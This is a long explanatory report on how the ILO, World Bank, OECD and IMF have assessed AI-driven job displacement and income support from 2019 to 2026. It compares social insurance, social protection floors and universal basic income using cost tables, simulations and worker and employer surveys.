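# The ILO, World Bank, OECD and IMF on AI and social protection, 2019 to 2026

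## Income support tied to work, and the ILO commission's proposals of 2019

Social protection means the public schemes that secure people's income and their access to health care. The largest schemes developed around paid work. Contributions from wages finance them, and people qualify through their employment records. Artificial intelligence (AI) could undermine this arrangement, because wages and employment records would both shrink if software took over much of people's work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advise governments on this problem, but they differ on whether income support should stay tied to employment, extend beyond it or be separate from it.

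In a hypothetical example, a call-centre clerk who earns 2,000 euros a month loses her job to software. If she has contributed for long enough, unemployment insurance pays her a share of her old wage, called the replacement rate, for some months. At 60 per cent, she gets 1,200 euros a month. After that she can apply for social assistance, which is funded from general taxation and requires no contributions but is limited to people who meet a test of income or need. If the guaranteed minimum income for her household is 900 euros and her partner earns 600, the couple gets 300 for as long as the need lasts. If he earns 1,500, they get nothing. A universal basic income (UBI) would pay her the same sum every month, before and after the dismissal, whatever her partner earned and whether or not she looked for work.

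Self-employed people have often paid no contributions and so have no insurance to claim. The same is true of school-leavers who never found a first job. Informal workers, who work outside labour law and social insurance and are common in low- and middle-income countries, may also lack the records needed to test their income. A universal basic income (UBI) would reach all of these groups, but it would also pay everyone else.

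The ILO, in which governments, employers and unions all vote, sets labour standards. Its conventions bind the countries that ratify them, while its recommendations are non-binding guidance. The World Bank lends to developing countries and advises them. The IMF lends to countries that cannot make their international payments, and it reviews its members' economic policies. The OECD compares the policies of its mostly rich members and advises them on the results. Much of what the four organisations publish is staff work, for which only the authors are responsible. A position is official only if an organisation's members or governing body have adopted it.

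### The commission and its two proposals on income

The ILO's Global Commission on the Future of Work was separate from the organization's staff and governing body. Guy Ryder, then the ILO's director-general, invited its members in 2017. Its co-chairs were Cyril Ramaphosa, president of South Africa, and Stefan Löfven, then prime minister of Sweden, who both had a background in trade unions. The ILO published the commission's report, *Work for a brighter future*, in January 2019, the organization's centenary year. In it, the co-chairs warned that some members might not agree with every proposal.

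The commission cited others' forecasts of automation, which ranged from 9 per cent of jobs at high risk in OECD countries to 56 per cent of jobs at risk in five South-East Asian countries, without choosing between them. The Indian news site The Wire reported that Ryder and Ramaphosa said at the launch that the commission had not estimated how many jobs robots would take because policy would shape the outcome. Its proposals are therefore not based on any particular level of job losses.

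The ILO commission made ten proposals in 2019. Four concern people's capabilities: a universal entitlement to lifelong learning, support through changes of job, a measurable agenda for gender equality, and social protection from birth to old age. Four more concern the institutions of work: a Universal Labour Guarantee, more control for workers over their hours, stronger collective representation, and human command over technology, including international rules for digital labour platforms. The last two would steer investment towards decent and sustainable work and reward businesses for thinking long term.

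The commission proposed two layers of social protection. The first is a social protection floor, the ILO's term for basic income security and health care guaranteed throughout life, which the commission wanted for "all in need". The second is contributory social insurance, which pays more. The commission accepted private savings only as a voluntary extra. *Universal Basic Income proposals in light of ILO standards* (Ortiz, Behrendt and colleagues, 2018) describes the floor as a set of guarantees that countries normally meet by combining social insurance with social assistance, so it need not be a single tax-funded benefit. The floor is official ILO policy in a way that the commission's report is not, because governments, employers and workers agreed on it in the Social Protection Floors Recommendation of 2012 (No. 202).

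The commission wanted governments to turn unemployment insurance, training and leave entitlements into an "employment insurance" that would help workers retrain both before and after losing a job. It did not specify a replacement rate or duration. It also called for at least a basic pension for everyone, so that old people could afford to stop working. To pay for social protection, it suggested raising taxes, reallocating public spending, widening insurance coverage and continuing employer contributions, though it conceded that the revenue base was already shrinking.

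Labour law in many countries protects employees but not people whom a platform or a client treats as independent contractors. The Universal Labour Guarantee would give every worker, whatever their contract, the right to organize and bargain collectively, and freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination. It would also guarantee an "adequate living wage", limits on hours and a safe workplace. Collective agreements or national laws could add to this minimum.

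A delivery rider would gain a good deal from that, but the dismissed clerk would gain nothing until she found work again, because only people in work receive a living wage. The commission wrote that "the employment relationship remains the centrepiece of labour protection." It wanted social insurance to cover the self-employed, and it wanted people to be able to carry benefits from one employer, sector or country to another, so that the benefits depended less on a particular job. But people would still earn those benefits through contributions from their earnings. Only the social protection floor would reach someone who had no work and had never contributed, and only if that person was in need. The commission's proposals would therefore make much of this protection available regardless of employment status, but most of it would still depend on having work.

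A UBI would have cut the second tie too, but the commission left it out. Ryder said at the launch that the members had "vigorously discussed" UBI and decided to make no direct reference to it. His reason, in The Wire's account, was that work is essential to people's lives and that "guaranteed income in a workless environment is not desirable". A Reuters report carried by NDTV has him saying much the same. His objection concerns the meaning of work, and he did not mention cost. It applies only to a future without work. A UBI also goes to people with jobs, so one can favour it without expecting or wanting such a future. And if work did disappear on a large scale, his objection would leave open what people should live on.

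### What a UBI would cost, in the ILO staff's reckoning

A few months before the commission reported, the ILO's social protection department had taken UBI much more seriously. Isabel Ortiz, its director at the time, and three co-authors tested UBI proposals against ILO standards and estimated their cost for 130 countries. The ILO does not take responsibility for the opinions in their working paper, and they declined to judge whether a UBI was feasible in any given country.

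Recommendation No. 202 calls for benefits that allow a life in dignity, and the paper uses the national poverty line as the measure of that. For forty high-income countries it uses a relative line, half of the median disposable income. In the first variant every resident receives the full amount, and in the second, children up to 15 receive half. If everyone gets the poverty line *z*, and output per head is *y*, the cost as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) is *z/y*. With half-rate children it falls to (*z/y*)(1 − *c*/2), where *c* is the share of children in the population. The half rate therefore saves most in young, poor countries. In a few of them the cost exceeds 100 per cent of GDP because the poverty line is higher than output per head.

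| Countries | Full rate for all (% of GDP, rounded) | Half rate for children (% of GDP, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 30 | 27 |
| Upper middle income | 23 | 20 |
| Lower middle income | 28 | 23 |
| Low income | 79 | 62 |
| All countries | 39 | 33 |

A UBI costs more in rich countries than in middle-income ones because rich countries' poverty lines rise with the median income, whereas poorer countries mostly base theirs on a fixed basket of basic needs. Even at this cost the benefit is modest, about 900 euros a month in Germany and 279 in Latvia. The cost figures exclude administration, and they do not subtract the benefits that a UBI would replace or the part that a government could tax back from people with good incomes. A smaller UBI costs much less, as IMF staff had found in 2017 with a benefit of a quarter of median income, but it does not keep a person without other income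 out of poverty.

The paper also calculates how large a basic income existing social protection spending could fund. If Japan divided its spending equally among its people, each would get about 616,000 yen a year, half of the poverty line for a single adult. Luxembourg comes closest to the poverty line among the rich countries compared, but still falls 15 per cent short. This is strong evidence against a "budget-neutral" UBI, in which the state abolishes other benefits and shares out the money.

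The paper is weaker on where the extra money should come from. Ortiz and her co-authors cite taxes on the financial sector that might raise from 1.9 to 23.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, a range too wide to plan with. They also count on recovering money lost to corruption and tax evasion, which governments have long been trying to do. More strikingly for the debate on aid, they estimate that a UBI for all low-income countries would cost more than 60 per cent of those countries' GDP but less than 0.7 per cent of world GDP.

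Ortiz and colleagues concluded that some forms of universal basic income (UBI) could meet ILO standards. The benefit would have to reach at least the national poverty line and rise with prices. It would have to cover all residents, not just citizens, and pay more to people with special needs, such as those with disabilities. The entitlement would have to be set in law, after consultation with employers and unions, and funded by progressive taxes. Health care, education and social insurance would have to remain in place. They called such a UBI the most radical way to provide the income part of a social protection floor, and suggested that a country that could not afford it could begin with universal child benefits or pensions.

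They then compared three ways of introducing a UBI in a rich country. In the first, a UBI at the poverty line replaces social assistance and other tax-financed benefits, while pensions and most other social insurance continue. They ruled out the second, in which employers stop contributing to social insurance, because employers pay on average 14 per cent of covered earnings and workers 7, so insurance would lose two thirds of its contributions. They also rejected the third, a UBI below the poverty line with private savings in place of social insurance, because it would leave nearly everyone worse off.

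The version of UBI that the paper accepts keeps social insurance but not unemployment benefits, which it says a UBI could possibly replace. Those are the benefits that matter most to a worker displaced by AI. The clerk would get about 900 euros a month instead of the 1,200 she would have received in unemployment benefits, and would be better off only after the point when those benefits would have run out. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's rule that a UBI should leave nobody worse off than existing benefits do.

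Guy Standing, Philippe Van Parijs and other supporters of UBI, whose arguments the paper reviews, have answers to Ryder and to the cost table. They say that much work is unpaid, especially caring for children and relatives, and that a basic income would make room for it. They add that means-tested benefits miss many of the poor and discourage recipients from taking a job, since they lose the benefit when they earn. A UBI avoids both problems and would also let workers turn down bad jobs. Pilots in Canada, India and Namibia showed no significant effect on employment, which is evidence against the fear that people would stop working, though a pilot pays out money without raising the taxes that a national scheme would need.

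Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght do not want to abolish the welfare state. They proposed a basic income of about 90 per cent of the poverty line in the United States, paid for by income tax, with social assistance and social insurance on top. The UBI alone narrowly misses the ILO staff's test of adequacy, but the proposal passes their test on insurance. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust, a British group, welcomed the ILO paper as "a useful attempt to connect two debates". The remaining dispute between supporters of this kind of UBI and supporters of the commission's floor is narrower than Ryder's remark suggests. They differ over whether a basic income should go to everyone or to "all in need".

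### Coverage gaps, platform work and AI, 2024 to 2026

The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* shows how far either side is from its goal. In 2023, 52.4 per cent of the world's people had at least one social protection benefit, up from 42.8 per cent in 2015. The other 3.8 billion had none. At that pace, coverage would become universal in 2073. The measure is generous because any one benefit is enough, so a mother who receives a child grant counts as covered even if nothing would replace her wage. Only 16.7 per cent of unemployed people received a cash unemployment benefit, up 1.3 percentage points in eight years. The share was 56.1 per cent in high-income countries, 17 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 2.5 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.2 per cent in low-income countries. Advice to strengthen unemployment insurance therefore means something very different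 in Malawi, which has almost none, from what it means in Germany.

The ILO estimates that low- and middle-income countries would need to spend another 1.4 trillion dollars a year, or 3.3 per cent of their combined GDP, to provide a social protection floor. Health care accounts for 2.0 percentage points of that and five cash benefits for the other 1.3. The estimate is not directly comparable with the cost of a UBI, at 20 per cent of GDP or more, because it covers only additional spending on people in particular situations, such as old age or disability, while the UBI figure is the whole cost of paying everybody. Low-income countries would need to spend another 52.3 per cent of their GDP to provide the floor, which the ILO considers unfeasible in the short term without help from abroad.

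One strand of the commission's programme became a treaty on 12 June 2026, when the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. It is the first binding global standard for gig work and, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), covers pay, safety, social security and management by algorithm. The labour-law site OnLabor attributes the convention's strength to its definition of platform worker, which applies regardless of employment status, and notes that the ILO opened negotiations over strong objections from employers. The convention applies the logic of the Universal Labour Guarantee to one sector. Like the guarantee, it protects people who have work, and it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

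Gilbert Houngbo, Ryder's successor, presented a report on AI, the ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026), to the same conference. He thought predictions that jobs would become scarce distracted from the lesson of earlier technologies, which had created new jobs as they destroyed old ones, though he did not dismiss the predictions. He relied on an ILO index that places about a quarter of the world's employment in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. Most of that employment is at the lower levels of exposure, where the ILO expects AI to assist workers more than replace them. The index dates from 2025, measures what the technology could do rather than how employers have used it, and leaves out AI built into robots.

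Houngbo went further than the commission had on income support. He wanted social protection systems to prepare for more unemployed people and first-time jobseekers, relax contribution rules for people with broken work histories, and attach benefits to the person instead of the employer. He also warned that automation may raise demand for benefits that require no contributions just as contributions and tax receipts fall. He mentioned possible remedies, including levies on digital platforms, taxes on digital profits and robot taxes, a form of automation tax (a tax on capital that replaces labour). He described these as options under discussion and endorsed none of them. His chapter on transitions treats social protection throughout as support for people returning to work.

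Houngbo's later statements take the same position. HRD's *ILO urges employers to share AI's productivity gains with employees* reports that his opening address to the conference called for a fair distribution of AI's gains through better wages, stronger labour protections and more inclusive growth. In Skai.gr's interview of 20 October 2026, *Γενικός Διευθυντής της Διεθνούς Οργάνωσης Εργασίας*, he named stronger social protection among the ILO's priorities for AI, along with skills and workers' rights, and said that AI should be judged partly by whether it creates better jobs. He did not specify a scheme, benefit level or source of funding for stronger social protection.

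Isabel Ortiz, who has since left the ILO, is far more alarmed. In *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State*, an opinion piece written with Bill Shoulder for the news agency Inter Press Service, Ortiz (2026) warned that AI was about to wipe out millions of jobs and drain the tax revenues that pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. This is her personal view, not the ILO's. Her numbers come from the IMF, which estimated that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. Ortiz and Shoulder take as many as one in three to be at high risk of replacement. For poorer countries, they go from describing jobs as at risk to calling them "jobs lost", which an estimate of exposure cannot show.

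Her warning and Houngbo's agree on funding, though, and the same problem affects the alternatives. Social insurance is funded by contributions from wages. Social assistance depends on general taxation, much of which also falls on wages, and so would a UBI financed by income tax, as Van Parijs and Vanderborght proposed for the United States. If AI moves a large share of national income from workers to the owners of capital, each of these schemes would need a new source of revenue, regardless of who was entitled to the benefits.

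## The World Bank's 2020 guide to universal basic income

The ILO commission left UBI out of its report, but World Bank staff wrote a book about it. In *Exploring Universal Basic Income*, Gentilini, Grosh and colleagues (2020) give governments a way to compare a UBI with their existing taxes and benefits. The editors neither recommend nor reject a UBI, and the book is staff work, not Bank policy. Michal Rutkowski, who headed the Bank's work on social protection, described it as the Bank's first analysis of the subject. The book deals mainly with low- and middle-income countries, whereas most writing on UBI concerns rich ones.

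The guide advises a government to first assess how well its present system works, and then decide what problem a UBI should solve, because that determines how much the UBI must pay and what it would replace. The government can then compare the UBI with the present system on eight points, though no scheme does best on all of them: how many people receive something, how strongly the money favours the poor, whether the benefit is large enough, how people respond to it, what it costs, who pays, whether it can win political support, and whether officials can deliver it.

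### What counts as a UBI

Gentilini and colleagues sort social assistance by three features. A scheme may cover everyone, a category such as children or old people, or only those in need. It may require recipients to work or send their children to school, or require nothing. It may provide cash, vouchers or goods. A UBI covers everyone, sets no conditions and pays cash. By this definition, most so-called UBI pilots do not qualify. Finland's, for example, paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 unemployed people.

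A guaranteed minimum income also pays cash, but only to those in need, and it often requires them to look for work. A negative income tax reaches further up the income scale, because the benefit shrinks by less than a euro for each euro earned. If it guarantees 1,000 euros and withdraws 50 cents per euro earned, someone who earns 600 euros receives 700 and has 1,300 in total. A UBI of 1,000 euros with a 50 per cent income tax leaves that person with the same total.

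A negative income tax requires the tax office to know what people earn, which is hard where most work is informal. A government can pay a UBI without that knowledge if it has revenue from a source other than income tax, such as oil.

The editors examine automation as one of three reasons for a UBI, along with repairing social protection and sharing out revenue from natural resources. They leave open how serious the threat from automation is. They cite estimates that range from a few per cent of jobs being susceptible to about half, all of which predate today's generative AI. They see informal work as the bigger difficulty in developing countries. It accounts for 81 per cent of workers in low-income countries and 46 per cent in upper-middle-income ones, so insurance financed from payrolls never reached most of the poor.

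Automation affects the guide's advice on design. The guide says that a UBI that protects people against long unemployment would have to secure a minimum living standard, whereas a dividend paid from natural resource revenue can vary with that revenue. It also concedes that, unlike unemployment insurance, a flat payment does not change when someone loses a job.

### The same money for everyone, or more for the poor

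An invented example shows the basic trade-off between a UBI and targeting. A village has 100 people, 20 of them poor, and a budget of 200. A UBI pays everyone 2. A targeted scheme pays 10 each to 20 people, but it mistakenly includes 8 who aren't poor and so reaches only 12 of the poor. If the village switches from targeting to the UBI, the 8 poor people the old scheme missed gain 2 each, and the other 12 lose 8 each. The total paid to the poor falls from 120 to 40.

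Gentilini and colleagues simulated the same switch using household surveys taken in ten countries between 2010 and 2016. They subtracted the social assistance each household received, mainly cash transfers, child grants and tax-financed pensions (in India, subsidized food), and divided the same money equally among all residents, including children. They did not change contributory pensions or unemployment insurance.

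The guide measures poverty in two ways. The poverty rate is the share of people below a poverty line, which ranged from 1.90 dollars a day in the poorest countries to 11 dollars in Chile and Russia. The squared poverty gap gives extra weight to the very poor, so a person 40 per cent below the line counts four times as much as a person 20 per cent below it. The table shows the reduction in each measure, in percentage points, compared with having no such benefits.

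| Country | Poverty rate, existing benefits | Poverty rate, UBI | Squared gap, existing benefits | Squared gap, UBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mozambique | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Nepal | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| India | 2.29 | 2.20 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| Indonesia | 1.84 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.71 |
| Brazil | 2.41 | 1.27 | 2.12 | 0.99 |
| Kazakhstan | 2.87 | 1.96 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
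| South Africa | 4.58 | 4.56 | 15.55 | 12.68 |
| Russia | 2.93 | 2.89 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Chile | 3.25 | 2.46 | 1.78 | 1.14 |

On the second measure, the existing benefits were on average about 60 per cent more effective than the UBI. That figure matches a simple average of the ten country ratios. Haiti, where both effects are close to zero, raises the average, and without it the advantage is just under 50 per cent. Russia is the exception because its benefits go mostly to groups such as veterans, and 80 per cent of the money reaches people who are not poor.

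About 30 per cent of people in the poorest fifth lost from the switch. Outside the three low-income countries, between 26 and 53 per cent of the poor lost, except in Russia, where 16 per cent did. The losses were also bigger than the gains. In the poorest tenth, the losers gave up 3.5 per cent of their country's average disposable income, and the winners gained 1.6 per cent. In Brazil more than 60 per cent of the poorest tenth lost, and in South Africa more than two thirds of the elderly did, because a small equal payment replaced a generous pension.

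A larger UBI avoids this. In the middle- and high-income countries, matching the existing effect on deep poverty would mean paying everyone at least the average benefit that current recipients get. If everyone received the average shortfall of the poor from the poverty line, the cost would be 7 per cent of GDP in Nepal, 20 per cent in Mozambique and at most 8 per cent in the middle-income countries. Only a payment equal to the full poverty line is certain to end poverty. It would cost 36 to 48 per cent of GDP in Haiti, Mozambique and Nepal, and 8 to 22 per cent in the other seven countries. (The ILO staff's costing, which used national poverty lines, came out higher on average.)

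### What taxes and job losses would change

Gentilini and colleagues had enough data to include taxes in their analysis for six of the countries. They compared three ways of raising the extra money: direct taxes such as income tax, taxes on consumption, and a lump sum from the richest tenth. The choice made little difference to poverty because the rich pay most of the tax under all three, but the burden on them would be very heavy. To finance a UBI with a meaningful effect on poverty, direct taxes on the richest tenth would have to rise from 2.2 to 68.4 per cent of income in India, from 5.4 to 38.4 in Chile, from 19.9 to 40.3 in South Africa and from 7.2 to 24.5 in Brazil. The rise in Russia would be smaller, from 9.0 to 13.2.

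Taxes also change who gains on balance, as the invented village shows. Suppose the 80 people who are not poor each pay 2.5 in tax to fund the targeted scheme. The 72 of them who get no benefit lose 2.5 each, and the 8 who get one by mistake gain 7.5. Now suppose the village instead pays a UBI of 10 to all 100 people and raises the tax on the 80 to 12.5 each. The UBI costs 1,000, five times as much as the targeted scheme, but the 72 still lose only 2.5 each because they get 10 back. The 8 now lose 2.5 each as well, and all 20 poor people get 10. Compared with the targeted scheme, the UBI shifts a total of 80 from the 8 people who were paid by mistake to the 8 poor people who were missed.

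A UBI therefore takes less from people than its gross cost. But a tax of 10 on everybody would cancel the UBI, so the village's tax collector has to be able to tell who is poor, which is the task the targeted scheme got wrong.

Targeting concentrates more money on the poor than a UBI does, but it misses many of them. Unconditional cash transfers deliver about 38 per cent of their spending to the poorest fifth and conditional ones about 45 per cent, while a UBI delivers 20 per cent before taxes. Targeted schemes miss people because officials misjudge incomes, and because some people never apply out of shame, because they do not know of the scheme or because they cannot face the paperwork. Renewing food assistance in New York City can require up to 17 types of document. Any list of the poor also soon goes out of date. In Africa, about a third of the population is persistently poor and another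 third falls in and out of poverty.

But a lack of money explains much of the gap in coverage, and a UBI would worsen the shortage. Between 34 and 47 per cent of people in Ethiopia, Kenya and Tanzania are poor, but safety nets there cover only 8 to 13 per cent of the population. Even perfect targeting would leave out most of the poor, and spreading the same budget over everyone would give each person very little. Supporters of universal benefits reply that voters will pay more for a scheme that includes them. Gentilini and colleagues find this argument reasonable but see little support for it in what countries have done.

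The guide concludes that a country whose social assistance already reaches most of the poor with decent benefits should fix that system's weak points rather than adopt a UBI, unless it wants one for another reason, such as job insecurity from automation. A UBI makes more sense where existing benefits are patchy or favour the better-off, provided that the money comes from progressive taxes, redirected energy subsidies or resource windfalls. The guide calls a UBI "financially daunting" for a typical low-income country.

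The simulations assume that people work and earn as they did in the surveys. This is a fair approximation for a reform in normal times, since the studies of cash transfers that the editors review mostly find small effects on work. But the simulations cannot show what a UBI would do after AI had displaced a large part of the workforce. They also do not compare a UBI with unemployment insurance. Only two of the ten countries simulated, Chile and Russia, are high-income, though the OECD has simulated a basic income for richer countries.

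If 20 of the village's 80 better-off people lose their jobs and become poor, a targeted scheme that still uses its old list reaches only 12 of the 40 poor people. A UBI of 10 reaches all 40 at once, and nobody has to apply. But the net cost to each of the remaining 60 rises from 2.5 to 6.7, as it would under a targeted scheme that paid 10 to all 40 poor people. Job losses therefore strengthen the case for paying people automatically but don't make it cheaper. The village would need to tax the software's owners or collect far more from people who still have jobs.

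### Mongolia, Iran and Alaska

Only Mongolia and Iran have had a national UBI, and neither kept it for long. Before Mongolia's 2008 election, the parties competed by promising cash from a mining boom. The government began paying every citizen in 2010, and from January 2011 the payment was about 17 dollars a month. The government had based the amount on the promises rather than on mining revenue, so it borrowed the difference. The scheme reduced poverty by up to a third, but public external debt rose from 31 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 48 per cent in 2012. In June 2012 the government went back to paying for children only.

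Iran paid for its UBI by cutting subsidies. In December 2010 the government let energy and farm prices rise, some of them twentyfold, and gave nearly everyone 40 to 45 dollars a month in compensation, at least a quarter of median income. It had planned to pay only the poor, but dropped the plan when the public objected to means testing. Studies found no overall fall in work. By 2018, however, inflation had cut the payment's value by at least two thirds, and the government had tried to exclude the rich.

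Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend, usually 1,000 to 2,000 dollars, from a fund that invests part of the state's oil wealth. Employment has not fallen, and part-time work has risen by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend seldom exceeds 7 per cent of recipients' income, so these results are weak evidence of how people would behave if they could live on the payment.

None of the three schemes was funded by taxing wages, so in that respect they are closer than the pilots to a UBI financed from the profits of AI. Mongolia's experience shows a risk of such a UBI, which is that its revenue can collapse when people are counting on a fixed payment.

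A UBI also requires officials to register every person once, link children to an adult, and have a way to pay everyone, though they do not have to check incomes. Iran had to make sure that every household could use a bank account before it raised prices. Administrative problems already keep people from receiving simple age-based benefits. In 22 African countries, up to 30 per cent of the old people entitled to social pensions did not receive them because their ages had not been established. In Argentina, 1.5 million children missed out on the universal child allowance in 2016, mainly because of problems with identity documents and school records. Gentilini and colleagues doubt that more than a very few low- and middle-income countries could introduce a full UBI soon, and the countries closest to being able to do so are those that need it least.

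### The Bank's position from 2019 to 2026

Some of the book's figures come from the Bank's earlier *World Development Report 2019*, on the changing nature of work. These include the cost of a UBI equal to the average shortfall of the poor: 19.3 per cent of GDP in low-income countries, 9.0 in lower-middle-income and 5.2 in upper-middle-income ones. Gentilini and colleagues also cite the report as one source of a new design for social protection. Tax-financed social assistance would support people whatever their work, subsidized insurance would cover catastrophic losses, and contributory insurance would continue for people who want to even out their income over time. The social assistance could be a UBI, but it need not go to everyone.

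By 2025 the Bank was concentrating on the people whom social protection still missed. Its new report on the subject counted 4.7 billion people with some coverage in low- and middle-income countries, a record, according to the World Bank's *Historic expansion in social protection in past decade* (2025), but three out of four people in low-income countries had none. The World Bank puts the number without adequate coverage at 2 billion and aims to reach 500 million more people by 2030. (The ILO's worldwide count is much higher, so the two organizations evidently measure coverage differently.)

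In its summary of the 2025 report, the World Bank recommends widening coverage through better databases and digital payments, helping recipients become self-reliant, and preparing systems for crises. It estimates that redirecting existing cash transfers to the poor could supply nearly half of the money needed to cover the poorest fifth, whereas a UBI would spread that money over everyone. The summary mentions neither UBI nor AI, so it adds nothing to the 2020 book's discussion of UBI. But the databases and payment systems would work equally well for a UBI or a targeted scheme.

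The Bank also hopes to help people through jobs. Its *How social protection helps people become self-reliant* (2025) says social protection is "not only about cash" but also about helping people into better work. However, according to the Bank's *Social Protection and Labor*, 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets will reach working age over the next decade, and the Bank expects only about 420 million new jobs, roughly one for every three of them. Training cannot close a gap that large, whether or not AI widens it.

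## The OECD's 2023 Employment Outlook and its evidence on AI and jobs

The OECD's 2017 policy brief *Basic Income as a Policy Option* simulated a budget-neutral basic income in Finland, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. The reform replaced most cash benefits for people below pension age, along with their tax-free allowances, with a flat payment. Each adult would have received 527 euros a month in Finland, 456 euros in France, 158 euros in Italy and 230 pounds in the United Kingdom. These amounts ranged from about a fifth of the poverty line to about half. People who had received little from the old benefits gained, while many early retirees and recipients of unemployment insurance lost, and poverty rose in some of the countries. Like the ILO and World Bank calculations, these results are evidence against spreading existing money across more people, but not against a UBI funded by new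 taxes.

The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2019* dealt with the people whom social insurance served badly. In some countries, the self-employed and people in temporary or part-time jobs were 40 to 50 per cent less likely than standard employees to receive income support when out of work. The OECD wanted governments to extend existing employment-based schemes to these workers, rather than replace the schemes, and to let workers carry entitlements from job to job. The ILO commission also favoured extension over replacement that year.

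### The 2023 estimate and survey

The OECD's next major study of the subject was the *Employment Outlook 2023* (OECD, 2023), which was mostly about AI. It appeared in July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and its chapter on jobs was subtitled "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)".

The Outlook's best-known estimate is that occupations at the highest risk of automation account for about 27 per cent of employment in OECD countries. It uses a method that Lassébie and Quintini developed for the OECD in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*. They asked AI experts how easily technology could replicate each of about 100 skills and abilities, then used O*NET, a US database of job requirements, to identify the occupations that depend on them. According to BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023), an occupation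 is at "highest risk" if it relies on more than 25 easily automated skills out of the 100. The OECD then used its 2019 employment data to count the people in these occupations. The share was highest in eastern Europe, where manufacturing and routine tasks are more common.

Lassébie and Quintini found that only 18 to 27 per cent of the skills in the highest-risk occupations were highly automatable, and they expected these jobs to change rather than disappear. The 27 per cent of employment in those occupations is therefore not a forecast of job losses. They also rated high-skilled occupations as safer because such work still depended on abilities that machines lacked, a judgement that quickly becomes outdated when machines improve.

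To find out what AI had already done, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in early 2022, in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four in five workers said that AI had improved their performance, and three in five that they enjoyed their work more, according to the OECD's *Using AI in the workplace*. About three in five had some worry about losing their job to AI within ten years, and one in five was very or extremely worried. Around 40 per cent expected AI to lower wages in their sector.

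The Outlook found no sizeable effect of AI on total employment or wages. In theory, AI can raise or lower employment. It displaces workers when it takes over their tasks, but it also creates new tasks, and if it lowers prices, customers may buy enough more that firms need extra staff. The OECD could not tell which effects would be larger. Few firms had adopted AI, and those that had adopted it preferred to wait for people to quit or retire, or to put off hiring, until its effects were clearer. These firms may later employ fewer people without announcing job cuts.

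### Advice on training and bargaining, with little on income support

The OECD recommended training, negotiation between employers and unions, and rules on AI at work. It wanted the rules to ensure that AI systems are safe and respect human rights, that people can understand how the systems reach decisions about them, and that it is clear who is accountable when something goes wrong. Existing anti-discrimination and privacy laws could do part of this, though the OECD doubted that a jobseeker can freely refuse an employer's request for personal data. It also wanted governments to help unions and employers build expertise in AI, citing Germany, where works councils may consult an outside expert when a firm introduces AI.

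The OECD's survey paper, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, provides some evidence for this advice. Workers whose employers had trained or consulted them reported better outcomes, but employers who consult their staff may be better employers in other ways too.

The Outlook's advice on income support mainly concerned inflation. Prices had risen faster than wages in nearly all OECD countries, and the OECD suggested in its policy summary that governments use targeted, temporary tax and benefit measures to protect the net income of poor households. The most detailed outside account of the Outlook, by the unions' advisory committee to the OECD, goes through the advice on AI topic by topic and mentions no benefit for people who lose their work to AI. Income support was at most a minor part of the OECD's advice to governments on AI in 2023.

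That committee, TUAC (2023), thought the OECD too optimistic about jobs. The surveys and case studies covered only two sectors in a few countries, which made them weak evidence about the rest of the economy, and they could reach only people who still had a job after their firm adopted AI. The workers' survey was online, so it left out anyone without internet access. The econometric studies that the OECD relied on used data that were several years old and predated large language models. TUAC also pointed to research that found that the firms most exposed to AI had advertised fewer jobs that did not require AI skills, even though total employment had not fallen. It warned that employment could stagnate if firms did not replace people who retired.

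These objections to the evidence are sound, and the last one anticipated much of what researchers have since found. TUAC proposed stronger unions and collective bargaining. These could secure a share of AI's profits for people with jobs and help them move to other roles within the firm, as in an agreement at the US delivery company UPS that favours retraining over dismissal. But the OECD itself described the beneficiaries of bargaining as "incumbent workers", which excludes people the firm never hired.

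### The 2026 surveys

The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, in more sectors than before. It published a brief on the results, *The employment impact of AI*, in December. The brief's abstract gives the number of countries as 14, but the OECD's survey page lists only 13. In Belgium and Poland the OECD surveyed only workers, so the employers' answers come from 11 countries.

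The OECD found no widespread displacement. Few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff. The risk appeared larger for low-skilled workers, people early in their careers and employees of large firms.

Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the preliminary results, reports that 39 per cent of employers that use AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11 per cent had reduced it. Among employers that do not use AI, 12 per cent had reduced their staff. Of the employers that use AI, 71 per cent expected it to have no effect on their headcount in the coming year. Among workers, 8 per cent knew of AI-related cuts at their own employer, and 16 per cent seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year.

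Among employers that linked cuts to AI, 47 per cent said that beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. Of these employers, 38 per cent had only frozen hiring, 28 per cent had only dismissed people, and 31 per cent had done both. About seven in ten had therefore frozen hiring.

In other surveys, too, most firms reported that AI had not affected employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, nine in ten of whom reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. In the US Census Bureau's survey of winter 2025–26, summarized in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 95.7 per cent of businesses reported no effect on employment in the previous six months, 2.3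 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease.

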